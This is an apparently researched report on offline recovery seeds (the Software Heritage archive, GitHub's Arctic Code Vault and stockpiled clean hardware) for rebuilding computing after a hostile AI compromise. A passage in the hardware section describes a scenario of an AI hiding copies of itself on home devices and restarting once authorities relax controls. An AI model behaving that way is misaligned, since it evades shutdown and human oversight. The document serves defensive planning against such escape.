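| Object | Identifier begins | What goes into the hash |
|---|---|---|
| The file hello.c | swh:1:cnt:c839dea9 | The file's content |
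| The directory that holds it | swh:1:dir:6ca2e444 | The name and hash of each entry |
| The first revision | swh:1:rev:1886826f | The directory's hash, the author, the date and a message |
| The second revision | swh:1:rev:a3ee21ad | The same details for the new state, plus the first revision's hash |
| The snapshot from the first visit | swh:1:snp:0861db5e | The names of the branches and releases, and the hashes they point to |

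Suppose an intruder changes "Hello" to "Hallo" in the file. The file's hash changes, which changes the directory's list of entries and therefore the directory's hash. The first revision gets a new hash because it includes the directory's, and so does every later revision. Someone who knows only the identifier of the latest revision can therefore detect a change to any file in it, or to any earlier revision. Version 1 uses SHA-1, an old hash function with known weaknesses, though the archive also records two newer kinds of hash for each file.

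A Software Heritage identifier is useful for an offline archive because it fits on one line of paper. Software Heritage visited the main Linux repository on 21 September 2020, and the snapshot's identifier begins swh:1:snp:c7beb243. A custodian who printed the full identifier could use it years later to check a copy of Linux from any source, even an untrusted one, given an uncompromised computer to calculate the hashes. Git's own revision numbers work the same way, and Software Heritage's tutorial explains that putting "swh:1:rev:" in front of one turns it into a SWHID.

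### The size of the archive and who holds copies

Software Heritage's *Activity Report 2025* states that the archive held over 27 billion unique files from over 421 million projects in December 2025. Di Cosmo's opening letter in the same report gives 56 billion files, which is probably a mistake, since Zacchiroli also gave 27 billion two months later. The latest count found is 27.8 billion, from a February 2026 announcement (Software Heritage, 2026). The archive held about 17 billion files in January 2024, so it has grown by roughly 5 billion a year. At that rate it would have passed 31 billion by October 2026.

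According to Software Heritage's *Archive copies*, the team runs two copies of the archive, the main one at Rocquencourt, near Paris, and the second in Microsoft's cloud. Other institutions independently run full copies, called *mirrors*, under agreements with Software Heritage. ENEA, Italy's agency for new technologies and energy, opened the first mirror to the public on 13 December 2023. GRNET, a Greek public body that provides research networks, followed in 2025. In February 2026 the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany was preparing a third, and IMDEA Software (2026), a research institute in Madrid, had announced a fourth.

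Software Heritage's *Hosting a mirror* puts the files that a mirror must store at about 3.6 petabytes in December 2025 (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes), growing by 750 terabytes a year. File system compression reduces this to about 2.4 petabytes, close to the 2 petabytes that Software Heritage usually quotes. The graph needs a separate database of 33 to 60 terabytes, not counting spare copies. The suggested setup also runs about 90 program instances, 64 of which only copy data from the main archive. The operator needs staff to handle legal requests and has to stop AI companies' bots from downloading the whole mirror.

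### How Guix recovers source code that has disappeared

GNU Guix, a tool that installs software by building it from source, already uses the archive for recovery on a small scale. Guix's definition of each package lists where to download the source code, what its hash must be, how to build it and which other packages it needs. In *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment*, Courtès, Sample and colleagues (2024) explain how they connected Guix to Software Heritage so that it could still find the code after the original site vanished.

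Source code often disappears from its original address. In a conference talk, *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment*, Tournier (2025) reports a check completed in mid-2024. Of the 8,794 sources that Guix used in May 2019, 8.5% were no longer at their original addresses. For the December 2022 release, it was 3.6% of 20,184. One missing file held the source code of a version of OpenJDK, a widely used set of Java tools, and 184 other packages depended on it.

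When Guix can't reach the original address, it tries the Guix project's own servers and then Software Heritage. It sends Software Heritage the hash from the package definition and gets back a SWHID. It then requests the directory from the Vault, the service that assembles files from the graph, which can take minutes to days to prepare it. Guix downloads the result and checks its hash before building anything. Tournier shows a run in which Guix recovered the source code of SCons, a build tool, when neither GitHub nor the Guix servers were reachable.

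Tarballs are harder to recover because Software Heritage unpacks them and keeps only the files inside. Packing the same files again usually produces a tarball with a different hash, since the compression settings and recorded times vary. Sample wrote Disarchive, a program that saves a description of how each tarball was packed. Guix combines this description with the files from Software Heritage to recreate the tarball exactly. In Tournier's example, Guix rebuilds the Python 3.12.2 tarball and checks the hash at three stages.

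The method doesn't always work. Software Heritage had files for a small package called guile-wisp, but their hash did not match the hash in the package definition, so Guix refused to build it until programmers fixed the bug. An old release of Guix also has only the recovery methods that existed when it came out, and in 2019 these were primitive. *Preservation of Guix (PoG) report 2023-03-13* (2023) could confirm that Software Heritage held 77.1% of the roughly 54,000 sources Guix had linked to since about the time of its 1.0 release in May 2019. Coverage was better for recent sources. Sample (2024), in *Preservation of Guix report for 2024-01-26*, found 98.5% coverage of sources from Subversion, an older alternative to Git.

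Guix is the best evidence that people can rebuild working software from the archive. But the process depends on three collections: the files at Software Heritage, the tarball descriptions on a Guix server, and the package definitions. To repeat it offline, custodians would need all three and a working copy of Guix to start from.

### What dated visits can reveal

Git lets a project's owner rewrite its history, and hosting sites do not keep a record of what the owner replaced. Software Heritage keeps the earlier version if it archived the project before the change. Zacchiroli describes a study of 111 million Git repositories that the archive had captured at least twice in different states. By comparing the snapshots, the researchers found altered histories in 1.22 million repositories, or about 1.1%. These involved 8.7 million revisions, and in about 77% of cases somebody had changed or deleted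 files retroactively.

Many of these changes were probably innocent, such as deleting a password that someone had published by mistake. But an intruder could use the same feature to slip a backdoor into a version that users believe is ten years old. A visit from before the change would show what the old version contained.

Visits also help show whether code existed before the cut-off date. The date on a revision comes from the programmer's computer, which can be set to any date, but Software Heritage itself records the date of each visit. The September 2020 visit to Linux is therefore good evidence that everything in that snapshot existed by then. How precisely people can date a change depends on how often the crawler visited, and the first two visits listed for Linux, in July 2015 and September 2016, are 14 months apart.

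An intruder who controlled the main archive could add a false visit record to make new code look old. The mirrors at ENEA and GRNET hold their own records, so a visit dated 2020 should already have been in ENEA's copy when it opened in 2023. The intruder would have to compromise several institutions for the forgery to pass a comparison. However, all the mirrors take their data from Software Heritage, so comparing them would not reveal anything that was already false when it arrived. Mirrors that run Software Heritage's own programs would also share any flaws in those programs.

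### What a rebuild would still lack

A country with a perfect copy of the archive would still need clean computers and a working compiler to build any of it. The archive has few binaries apart from those that programmers put in their repositories. It also lacks most proprietary programs and device firmware, because their makers never published the source code, and it doesn't provide ready-made environments for building software. Package definitions like those in Guix partly make up for the missing environments, but Tournier counts more than 477 packages that a single research program depends on. Software Heritage plans to gather packages and documentation too.

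The archive also collects hostile code. Under Software Heritage's *Content policy*, nobody vets what the loaders bring in, and almost anyone can publish code on GitHub for them to find. A backdoored release such as xz 5.6.0 gets an identifier (SWHID) as valid as a clean release's. Because SWHIDs come from hashes, any replacement of an old file with new code is detectable. But a SWHID doesn't show whether the code is safe, so people rebuilding in a hurry could choose a bad version from among the good ones.

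Some files are also missing. In the Software Heritage tutorial, a search through the source code of the programming language Rust found 14 files that were absent from both the sample data and the copy in Amazon's cloud. Most were tests or documentation, and the main archive may still have them, but one missing file can stop a program from building. The directory still lists the names of missing files, so people can see what they need to find.

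Public access to the archive would be too slow in an emergency. Counting the lines in 11 short text files from one revision of Git takes an hour through the public service, but a second on a laptop that already has the data.

### How removal requests work

The law sometimes requires Software Heritage to delete material from its archive. Someone who believes the archive holds their copyrighted code can send Inria a request under French law, giving their identity, the exact location of the material and the legal reasons. They also have to show that they contacted the person who published it, or explain why they couldn't. If the team accepts the request, it removes the material from the main archive.

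According to Software Heritage's *Takedown notices on mirrors*, mirrors do not automatically delete material that the main archive removes. The team emails each mirror operator the project's address and the reason for the removal. Operators should hide the material as soon as possible, then decide under their own country's law whether to delete it or make it available again. Software Heritage wants to avoid unnecessary deletions, and gives the example of youtube-dl, a video-downloading program that GitHub removed but Software Heritage would have kept.

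This arrangement offers some protection against an intruder, because deleting a compiler from the main archive would not delete it from the Italian and Greek mirrors. But a forged email might persuade the mirrors' operators to hide it for a while. Software Heritage intends to replace the emails with a list that mirrors read as soon as possible, and an intruder who controlled that list might be able to hide code on every mirror at once.

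An offline copy would be safe from forged removal requests, but it would make genuine ones harder to carry out. Custodians can't erase one file from a write-once disc, so they might have to destroy the disc and write a new one without it. They would need legal advice on this before they started.

### Putting a copy offline

Software Heritage's published descriptions of its copies don't mention an offline one. Both of the team's own copies are online, though the page describing them uses figures from 2022 and may be out of date. According to Software Heritage's *Mirror Operations*, mirrors stay current by reading a continuous feed of changes and fetching new files from the main archive, so they are online too. GitHub's *Our Approach* lists Software Heritage among its online partners, separately from the film reels that GitHub keeps offline. Software Heritage's removal policy has a rule for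 "online mirrors", which suggests that someone has considered an offline one.

Copying the whole archive would take months at the lowest speeds its engineers consider acceptable. Software Heritage's *A practical approach to efficiently store 100 billions small objects in Ceph*, a design document for its storage system, requires the system to deliver at least 100 megabytes and 3,000 files a second. At 100 megabytes a second, copying 2 petabytes takes about 231 days. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry the same data in about 19 days, but fetching 27 billion files at 3,000 a second would still take 104 days, so the number of files would become the bottleneck. Most of the files are tiny, so custodians would do better to copy them in large bundles than to fetch each one separately.

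The finished copy, at two petabytes, would fit on 112 tapes of 18 terabytes each, a little over twice as many as South Korea's lost G-Drive would have needed. A typical drive writes such a tape in about 12 hours, so four drives could finish in about two weeks if the data were already on site.

An outside group could not simply download everything, because Software Heritage, in its *Terms of use for bulk access*, tells anyone who wants a copy for use elsewhere to consider setting up a mirror. The easiest way to get a full offline copy would probably be to ask an existing mirror operator, such as ENEA, to write its data to tape once a year and lock the tapes away. ENEA already has the data and an agreement with Software Heritage, though the agreement might have to change to allow this.

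Most custodians don't need the whole archive. The activity report describes a project that compressed the archive's C, C++, Java, JavaScript and Python source code from 78 terabytes to 3, which would easily fit on one tape. That version is for research, and people would still need the graph to put the files back into their directories.

A smaller and more practical choice would be the sources for one complete set of packages, such as the 20,184 in the December 2022 release of Guix. When Tournier's team checked, more than 96% were still at their original addresses. Custodians could download those directly, compare each with its published hash, and use Software Heritage only for the remaining 730 or so.

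## The GitHub Arctic Code Vault

Software Heritage has described only online copies of its archive. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned website where programmers share code, has stored a similar collection offline. Its Arctic Code Vault is a set of film reels in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, a group of Norwegian islands in the Arctic. GitHub made it for historians and for anyone who needs lost software centuries from now, not for rebuilding after a hostile AI.

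### What GitHub stored

On 2 February 2020, GitHub copied every public repository that met at least one of three conditions:

- Somebody had changed it since 13 November 2019, when GitHub announced the project.
- It had at least one star, which is a user's bookmark, and somebody had changed it in the past year.
- It had at least 250 stars, however old it was.

GitHub took only the latest state of each repository's default branch, usually the main line of development, and packed it into a single file. It left out binaries larger than 100 kilobytes unless the repository had at least 250 stars. According to GitHub's *FAQ*, the copies leave out the history of earlier changes, but each includes a list of contributors. If a program depends on a library, the vault has that library only if the programmers kept it in their own repository or it was also on GitHub.

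The snapshot was 21 terabytes. Piql, a Norwegian company that stores data on film, wrote it to 186 reels in Drammen, and the reels flew to Svalbard in the hold of a passenger plane. GitHub had planned to escort them, but the pandemic prevented it. The reels entered the mine on 8 July 2020. *GitHub open source code now stored forever*, published by the site's operator, Arctic World Archive, describes this as GitHub's second deposit, after one of 6,000 important repositories.

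In September 2022 GitHub added the *Tech Tree*, a collection of mostly human-readable works on software, computers and the technologies behind them. It also includes Wikipedia in five languages and Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* gives the vault's new total as 188 reels.

GitHub had hoped the Tech Tree might even help people build computers again. In Arctic World Archive's *The GitHub Tech Tree*, Jon Evans, the program's founding director, more modestly calls it "not so much a guide as a collection of resources". People rebuilding within a few years would already know what a computer is, so Stack Overflow's answers to practical problems might be the most useful part.

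### How Piql puts files on film

*Piql. Long-term preservation technology study* (Sabliński and Trujillo, 2021), by two Piql employees, describes the process. The company's *piqlFilm* is 35 mm polyester film coated with tiny silver crystals that darken in light. A full reel is 950 metres long.

Software first cuts the files into pieces that each fit on one frame of film, then adds error-correcting data. A simple version of error correction is to store the numbers 3 and 5 together with their sum, 8. If the 5 is lost, a reader can recover it by subtracting 3 from 8. Piql uses Reed–Solomon codes, as CDs do. These codes apply the same idea with more extra values, so they can repair several losses at once. The software also spreads the data over several frames, so people can recover everything even if a few whole frames are lost.

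A chip with 4,096 by 2,160 tiny mirrors then projects each frame onto the film as a pattern of dots, like a very dense QR code. Each dot is about six thousandths of a millimetre wide. Chemical baths develop the pattern and wash away the crystals that the light did not reach. The film then no longer reacts to light, so nobody can write to it again.

Each reel also has pages that people can read with a lamp and a magnifying glass. According to Piql, these pages include a description of the format, the source code of the decoding program and an explanation of C, the programming language it is written in. GitHub added its own guide in five languages. GitHub's *The Arctic Code Vault starts production* (2020) says that a readable index gives the location of each repository.

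### Reading the film back

To recover a file, people photograph its frames and run a program that finds the dots, corrects errors and joins the pieces. Piql's *APPENDIX A. Requirement specification for image output from a reading device* recommends a sensor at least 11,200 pixels wide, which is more than most cameras have. Someone with an ordinary camera and enough time could perhaps photograph each frame in overlapping sections.

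The decoding program is free, but according to Piql's *Boxinglib*, building it requires a C compiler and several other tools. People could type in the printed source code, but they would first need a clean computer with a working compiler. They would also need a program to decompress the files, according to Hackaday's *Why Did GitHub Ship All Our Software Off to the Arctic* (2020).

TechRadar's *A video of GitHub's extraordinary deep-freeze archiving project has emerged* reports 65,000 frames per reel, or about 12.1 million across the 186 reels. The 21 terabytes of data therefore average about 1.7 megabytes per frame. A frame has 8.8 million dots, which would hold only 1.1 megabytes if each dot were either black or white, so Piql must be using several shades of grey.

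The time needed to read all this depends on the scanner. Piql sells a reader that scans 12 frames a second. An older professional film scanner from the camera maker ARRI scans between 0.25 and 1.3 frames a second at its highest resolution, where its images are still only about half as wide as Piql recommends. The table assumes one scanner running day and night, with no time lost changing reels.

| Scanner | Frames a second | One reel | All 186 reels |
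|---|---|---|---|
| Piql's reader | 12 | 1.5 hours | 12 days |
| An improvised scanner | 1 | 18 hours | 140 days |
| ARRI's scanner, standard version | 0.25 | 3 days | 560 days |

People rebuilding computers would rarely need every reel. Piql's reader can wind through a full reel in under six minutes and would scan a 200-megabyte project in about ten seconds. Before that, somebody has to fetch the film from Svalbard, and it needs 24 hours to warm up after cold storage.

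The film reader weighs 200 kilograms and contains several computers. One runs Linux and controls the film, graphics processors decode the images, and the operator uses a built-in Windows machine. If an intruder had altered the decoding software, the software could add a backdoor to the source code and still report that the hash matched. To avoid this, the custodians could use the reader only as a camera and decode its images on a different machine. Storing a reader next to the film would also help, since a new one from the factory might not be trustworthy after a worldwide compromise.

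After developing a reel, Piql's staff normally scan every frame, rebuild the files and compare their hashes with the originals before sending the reel to storage. Presumably they did this for GitHub's reels in 2020. Nobody appears to have published a test of reading the reels since they reached Svalbard, or of building working software from their contents.

### What the 1,000-year claim rests on

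GitHub says the film will last for 1,000 years. Nobody can test that directly, so laboratories keep samples at high temperatures, measure how fast they deteriorate, and calculate how long the same damage would take in cool storage. They usually use the Arrhenius equation, in which lifetime is proportional to e^(E/RT), where T is the absolute temperature, R is a constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), and E is the energy needed to start the damaging chemical reaction.

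Suppose, for illustration, that E is 100 kilojoules per mole. One year at 80 °C then does as much damage as about 1,070 years at 20 °C. If E is 90, the same year corresponds to only about 530 years, so a 10% error in measuring E changes the predicted lifetime by a factor of about two. The method also assumes that film decays by the same reaction in a hot oven as in a cold mine.

Piql's own figure for the film's lifetime has changed. *Superior Write Once for Archival Data Permanence*, a company presentation by Watanabe, gave a "documented lifetime of 500 years". In The Broadcast Bridge's *Film preservation for 500 years on film*, Piql's managing director said that tests by the laboratory Norner confirmed at least 500 years and that studies by the Image Permanence Institute predicted about 1,200 for film of this type. The Norner report that Sabliński and Trujillo cite for the claim of more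 than 1,000 years dates from October 2021, 15 months after GitHub put its reels in the mine.

The two figures may not conflict. The 500-year figure in Piql's technical documentation is for storage at 21 °C, while Sabliński and Trujillo base the 1,000 years on the temperature of the Arctic site, and film lasts longer in the cold. A recovery seed needs to last for decades at most, so either figure would be more than enough.

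### The vault as a recovery seed

The vault's main advantage is its date. GitHub took the snapshot in early 2020, more than a year before it introduced Copilot, its AI coding assistant, and it is very unlikely that any AI system of that time could have planted a backdoor in it. A file's date is easy to fake, but this snapshot has been on film in a mine since July 2020, and several organisations announced the deposit at the time. Few other collections this large are such good evidence of what public code looked like before AI models began writing it.

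A hostile AI also could not change the film over a network. Sabliński and Trujillo write that the film "cannot be hacked", which is fair for a developed reel. But an intruder in GitHub's or Piql's computers in the spring of 2020 could have altered the files before Piql hashed them and wrote them to film.

Software Heritage's identifiers offer a partial check, because they depend only on a file's contents. Custodians could compute the identifier of a file from the film and compare it with the one Software Heritage recorded for it around the same date. Directory identifiers would often not match, because GitHub left out many large binaries.

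People can read the vault's guide and the decoder's source code by eye, which is valuable because they have to trust the decoder before they can trust anything else on the reel. The stored programs, however, are patterns of dots. Someone who wrote down one dot a second without stopping would need 102 days to copy a single frame, and would then have to decode it.

The lack of history is a serious problem because GitHub took whatever was on each default branch that day, which was often unfinished work. For example, Linux 5.5 came out on 26 January 2020, and when GitHub took its snapshot on 2 February, Linux's lead developer, Linus Torvalds, was partway through the two weeks in which he accepts most of the changes for the next version. The vault's main copy of Linux is therefore an untested mixture of 5.5 and 5.6. Without the history, nobody can use that copy to recover the finished release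 from a week earlier, or compare it with older versions to look for a backdoor. According to Arctic World Archive's *Guarding Open Source Code for Eternity*, the earlier deposit of 6,000 repositories also includes Linux, which may help.

The vault would also be an unreliable place to find a compiler. The gcc project hosts its source code elsewhere, so the vault has it only if somebody kept a qualifying copy on GitHub. A less popular project may not build if it needs one of the binaries that GitHub left out.

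The code is also more than six years old and has every flaw that programmers have fixed since. GitHub said it would review the program every five years and might then take another snapshot, so the first review would have been due in 2025. It doesn't seem to have deposited a second snapshot. In June 2026, the newest post on GitHub's blog page about the vault was from September 2022. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reports more than 230 new repositories every minute. At that rate GitHub gains about 120 million a year, roughly as many as it had in total when the reels went into the mine.

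All 186 reels are at one site, which the public cannot visit, and GitHub's published pages don't explain who could request a reel in an emergency. However, according to GitHub's *Greatest Hits*, GitHub gave a smaller set of more than 17,000 popular and widely used repositories, on the same kind of film, to the Bodleian Library in Oxford, the Bibliotheca Alexandrina in Egypt and Stanford's libraries in California. GitHub expects these repositories to be the ones that matter if anybody needs the archive for practical purposes.

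The Greatest Hits would probably be a better starting point for a rebuild than the main vault. They hold thousands of repositories rather than millions, so people would have far less film to read. Their small size also suits them to a test that nobody seems to have published, in which a team would borrow one library's reels, decode them on a disconnected computer and try to build a working system from them.

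Custodians could also store their own collection on piqlFilm and avoid most of the vault's gaps. They could choose finished releases, include the binaries and compilers, and keep each program's history. Piql says a reel holds 120 gigabytes, so the 403 gigabytes of Debian 13 packages would fit on four reels. At the speeds Sabliński and Trujillo report, Piql could write, develop and check each reel in about three hours.

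## Stockpiled hardware

A tape or a reel of film is useless without a clean machine to read it. After a worldwide compromise, people would also need clean machines to run the first compiler and write the first installation disks for other computers. An implant in any of these machines could alter whatever passed through it. A single desktop PC could do all of this, but custodians who keep only one are relying on it to start after years in a box.

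### Spares, seed machines and a replacement fleet

A hardware reserve can hold *spares*, which replace broken equipment; *seed machines*, which people use to restore other machines; or a *replacement fleet*, which replaces every machine in use. These three kinds of reserve differ enormously in size.

Suppose an organisation has 45,000 PCs, about as many as Maersk rebuilt in 2017, and has stored 100 clean workstations. Technicians use each workstation to restore five old PCs a day, which leaves time to open each PC and rewrite its firmware. In 90 days they restore all 45,000 (100 × 5 × 90). If the intruder has put implants in the old PCs' firmware that nobody can remove, the organisation has only the 100 stored workstations to use.

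The table assumes a price of $800 per machine and that 2% of PCs break each year.

| Reserve | Purpose | Machines needed for 45,000 PCs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spares | Replace PCs that break in a year | 900 | $720,000 |
| Seed machines | Restore the existing PCs | 100 | $80,000 |
| Replacement fleet | Replace every PC | 45,000 | $36 million |

The size of the reserve therefore depends mainly on whether people can trust their existing equipment again. Even if they recovered 90% of the old PCs, they would need 4,500 new ones to replace the rest, or 45 times the number of seed machines.

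Advice for ordinary break-ins usually assumes that people can recover the old equipment. *Restoring and Recovering Resources*, an old Red Hat software manual for administrators, states that a clean reinstallation removes any backdoor. It does remove backdoors on the disk, but not those in firmware. In 2018 the security company ESET described LoJax, an implant in the main board's firmware that survived both reinstallation and a new disk.

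A technician can remove an implant like LoJax with a *chip programmer*, a small device that clips onto the firmware chip and writes to it directly while the computer is off, so the implant isn't running and can't interfere. But a PC also has firmware in its disk, network card and other parts, and some of it is inside chips that a clip can't reach. It may be cheaper to replace those parts than to clean them. Rewriting firmware can't remove an implant that a factory built into the processor's circuits.

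Gruetzemacher thinks replacing all hardware would almost certainly work but is unlikely to happen. He describes how an AI might split a copy of itself among many people's home devices, where a small program would monitor the news and restart the AI once the authorities began to relax their controls. A full replacement would have to include those devices too. Factories ship roughly 250 million PCs a year, so replacing a billion would take about four years at the normal rate, and the factories' own computers would also be under suspicion.

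A reasonable plan is to store enough seed machines to restore the existing equipment, plus enough complete replacements to run the most important services if restoration fails. A hospital might manage with 50 trusted PCs in its emergency department and pharmacy and paper elsewhere.

### What to store

The computers should be common models, which are easier to repair and find drivers for, with wired keyboards and no radio hardware. Most of the other equipment is cheap, but even a missing cable could stop the work.

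| Item | What people would use it for | What to check before storing it |
|---|---|---|
| Workstations | Reading media, compiling, writing installation disks | That they start from the archive's own discs |
| Switches and routers | Connecting restored machines to one another | That their settings can be changed without a cloud account |
| Disc, tape and film readers | Getting the software out of the archive | That they read the exact media in the archive |
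| Chip programmers | Reading and rewriting firmware | That the clips fit the chips, and that the control software works offline |
| Cables and adapters | Connecting all of this | That there is a spare of each |
| Power supplies | Replacing the part of a PC most exposed to electrical faults | That the connectors fit |
| Multimeters and an oscilloscope | Finding out why a stored machine won't start | That they work without a network |
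| Blank discs and USB sticks | Carrying the clean software to other machines | That there are enough for the planned rate of work |

Tenth-generation drives for the LTO tape format, released in 2025, cannot read the 18-terabyte tapes of the ninth generation. Custodians who wait to buy a drive until they need one may find only incompatible models on sale. Custodians should therefore store at least two drives with the tapes, along with the card and driver that connect each drive to a computer.

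Custodians who want to keep old discs away from newer ones need one workstation for reading old copies, another for handling anything newer, and a spare for each. With those four workstations, two tape drives and a few chip programmers, a small organisation could begin a slow rebuild.

### How stored electronics age

Computer parts age even when unused. The most obvious risk is to *flash memory*, which holds data as electric charge that slowly leaks away. Solid-state drives (SSDs), USB sticks and firmware chips all use it.

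JEDEC, an industry body that sets standards for chips, requires SSDs to keep their data without power for at least one year at 30 °C if they are made for personal computers, and three months at 40 °C if they are made for servers (Cox, 2011, *JEDEC SSD Endurance Workloads*). AnandTech's *The Truth About SSD Data Retention* explains that these figures apply to drives that have already reached their maker's limit for data written. A new drive in a reserve should keep its data much longer. One blogger, inphobia, in *how long will a powered off ssd retain it's data?*, found no data loss on 20 used Intel server drives after just over a year without power, but this informal test gives little evidence about storage for ten years.

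SSDs keep data longer in cool storage. Bushell-Embling (2015) reports in *How safe is your SSD-stored data?* that on some SSDs, each 5 °C rise in temperature halves how long the data lasts. If the same rule held at lower temperatures, a worn drive that kept its data for one year at 30 °C would keep it for four years at 20 °C and eight at 15 °C.

Powering on an SSD also helps preserve its data, because the drive then refreshes the charge in its memory cells, according to Dell's *PowerEdge* support page. Intel's *SSD Data Retention* says that data with a retention time of one year will last indefinitely if custodians rewrite it at least once a year. Rewriting is safer, because they can't see whether a drive has finished refreshing.

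An even simpler approach is to store the software on write-once discs and install it when the machine is needed, so that the SSDs hold nothing important. The custodians should still test the drives, because IBM's *Potential for SSD data loss after extended shutdown* warns that a long period without power can make the drive itself fail. Makers of the flash chips that hold a main board's firmware typically quote 20 years of data retention, but the custodians should keep a copy of that firmware on disc too.

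*Capacitors* smooth the flow of electricity in power supplies and main boards. In the aluminium electrolytic type, a layer of aluminium oxide insulates the metal from an acidic liquid. During storage the acid eats into the layer, so more current leaks through. *Rebuilding the Dielectric*, an article by the manufacturer KEMET, recommends treating a capacitor if it shows increased leakage after more than 18 months between 5 and 35 °C. The treatment is to apply the rated voltage for an hour, or until the leakage settles below the limit, while restricting the current. The layer then grows back, using oxygen from water in the liquid.

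Teverovsky (2023), in a paper for NASA, confirms that makers of aluminium capacitors generally recommend this after long storage. KEMET's *Aluminum Electrolytics and Applied Power* advises against leaving the power on permanently to preserve them, and the repair reaction gradually uses up the water. Rival manufacturer Würth Elektronik argues in *Afraid of aging* that many fears about shelf life date from the 1960s, when the materials were much worse. Both companies sell capacitors, so they have some reason to be reassuring. Running each stored machine for an hour or two a year takes so little effort that the custodians can do it without knowing whether the fears are justified.

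Chips seem to last very well. *Long Term Storage Evaluation of Semiconductor Devices* (Smith, Lange and colleagues, 2021), a study for the chip maker Texas Instruments, examined 56 batches of the company's chips that had spent 10 to 21 years in warehouses below 30 °C and 80% humidity. The researchers soldered more than 480 of the chips and none failed. The sealed bags had kept moisture out, and the cards that change colour in damp air still worked. In an earlier Texas Instruments study, *Component Reliability After Long Term Storage* (2008), Madsen complained that companies recycle many chips merely because they have been on a shelf for two years. The US military once required a new electrical test after three years, but dropped the rule in 1995.

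These studies covered loose chips rather than finished computers, which also contain fans, connectors and batteries. The small battery that runs a PC's clock may be flat after ten years, so the custodians should keep fresh ones and set the date by hand. Desktop PCs are a better choice for a reserve than laptops, whose lithium-ion batteries lose capacity in storage and occasionally catch fire.

To protect the machines from moisture, the custodians can seal each one in a moisture-barrier bag with a drying agent and an indicator card, as chip makers do with chips. They should not rely on the bag to shield the machine from an electromagnetic pulse. Once a year, somebody opens each bag, checks the card, starts the machine from a write-once disc, tests its memory and disk, and seals it up again. At two hours per machine, testing 100 machines would take one person five weeks. Testing half of them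 in spring and half in autumn would prevent a faulty test disc or a power surge from damaging them all.

### Buying machines without being targeted

An intruder who knows that an order is for a recovery seed can tamper with the hardware during shipping. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of security for devices connected to the brain, cites reports from 2013 and 2014 that the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment in transit and put implants in it. It also cites a Bloomberg Businessweek article about implants in server motherboards, but the companies named in the article denied its claims.

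The simplest protection is to buy from ordinary shops. A few people each visit several shops, roll dice to choose a machine from the shelf, pay in cash and take it away themselves. If an intruder has altered one in every 1,000 PCs on sale, a set of 100 has about a 10% chance of including at least one altered machine. A single delivery of 100 workstations to a known archive would let the intruder alter all of them. The custodians should also keep their inventory on paper, since a hostile AI might read their purchase records.

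Buying machines at random does not help if every machine the factory makes contains the implant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a similar problem, in which rival countries need a data centre they can all trust. They would need to be confident that none of the many companies in the chip supply chain had introduced a weakness. Processors with openly published designs are a possible alternative, but they are far slower than the best AI chips. Speed matters much less for a recovery seed, which has to compile programs rather than train AI models. However, an open design does not prove that the factory followed it.

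Custodians can reduce the risk by stocking machines from several makers. If each maker independently had a 10% chance of having its products altered by an intruder, a reserve with machines from four makers would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing no clean ones. In practice, mixing brands gives less protection than this because most PCs use processors from Intel or AMD and many brands buy their firmware from the same few suppliers. The custodians would also still have to work out which machines were clean.

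The date matters for hardware as it does for software. A PC that left the factory in 2020 cannot contain an implant that an AI designed in 2026, if nobody has changed its firmware since. But most PCs from 2020 have been connected to the internet, so their firmware may have changed. Unsold old stock is better if the custodians can find it. Otherwise they can buy a used machine, replace its disk and rewrite the firmware that a chip programmer can reach. For a new machine, they should record the manufacturing date as well as the purchase date, and never connect it to a network, even to update it.

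Factory seals provide little assurance, because anyone able to intercept a parcel can probably copy the tape. After checking the machine, the custodians can add their own seals. A cheap method is to paint the screws with glitter nail varnish, photograph the pattern, and keep a print. The pattern is very hard to reproduce after someone opens the case. This method only reveals tampering that happens after the photograph is taken.

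### Existing reserves of machines and parts

Many organisations keep a few spare machines, as CISA's *Ransomware Guide* advises, in case they prefer not to rebuild on the original ones. Red Hat recommends keeping complete systems ready with all their software installed, so that staff only need to add recent data. It also warns that connecting a backup system to the main network defeats the purpose of having one. Neither document specifies how many machines to keep, and both are meant for organisations that can still buy more.

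Electric utilities have planned more carefully how many spares to keep, because large power transformers are expensive and slow to replace. Since 2006, US utilities have been able to share spares through the Spare Transformer Equipment Program. Members agree to keep a certain number of transformers. If terrorists destroy a member's substation and the president declares an emergency, the other members must sell it their spares.

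A proposal for a government transformer reserve has made less progress. In 2015 Congress told the Department of Energy to plan one, but two years later the department recommended relying mainly on voluntary action by the industry. *Strategic Transformer Reserves* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, explains the practical difficulties. A large transformer costs several million dollars, and up to $10 million according to some utilities. One utility paid over $400,000 to move one about 275 miles. Another utility's wait for a new one had grown from 12–18 months to 18–36 months. Many transformers are custom designs, so a national reserve would need numerous types. Government purchases could also make the shortage worse for other buyers.

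In 2024 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), a group of industry leaders and state and local officials that advises the US president, returned to the idea of a transformer reserve. Utility Dive reported that the reserve would not be physical. NIAC's draft report, *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers to Ensure Reliability* (2024), makes producing more transformers in the United States a top priority. Relying on new production may be right for transformers, but it would be a poor approach for computers after a worldwide compromise, when the factories' own machines might be unusable.

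Most of GAO's objections are weaker for PCs, which are cheap, fairly standard and light enough to carry. The objections apply more to industrial controllers and hospital scanners, which come in many incompatible types. GAO also points out that spare transformers face the same storms and attacks as working ones. A spare PC is similarly exposed if it downloads the same updates as the rest of the office.

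Armed forces already stockpile small parts, because they keep ships and aircraft for decades, long after chip makers have stopped producing the components. A maker commonly gives customers about six months' notice to place a final order, and a military buyer may then purchase enough to last the remaining life of the equipment. Buyers who miss the final order have to search for leftover stock. In 2002 NASA was looking on eBay for Intel 8086 processors, a 1978 design, to keep test equipment for the space shuttle's boosters running.

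Suppose a navy has 200 radars, each of which needs a new chip every ten years on average, and plans to use them for 20 more years. It should expect 400 failures. If the failures are random, a stock of 440 chips has about a 98% chance of being enough. A small user who expects only four failures needs eight chips for the same chance. One hundred such users would need 800 chips if each kept its own stock, but only 440 if they shared one.

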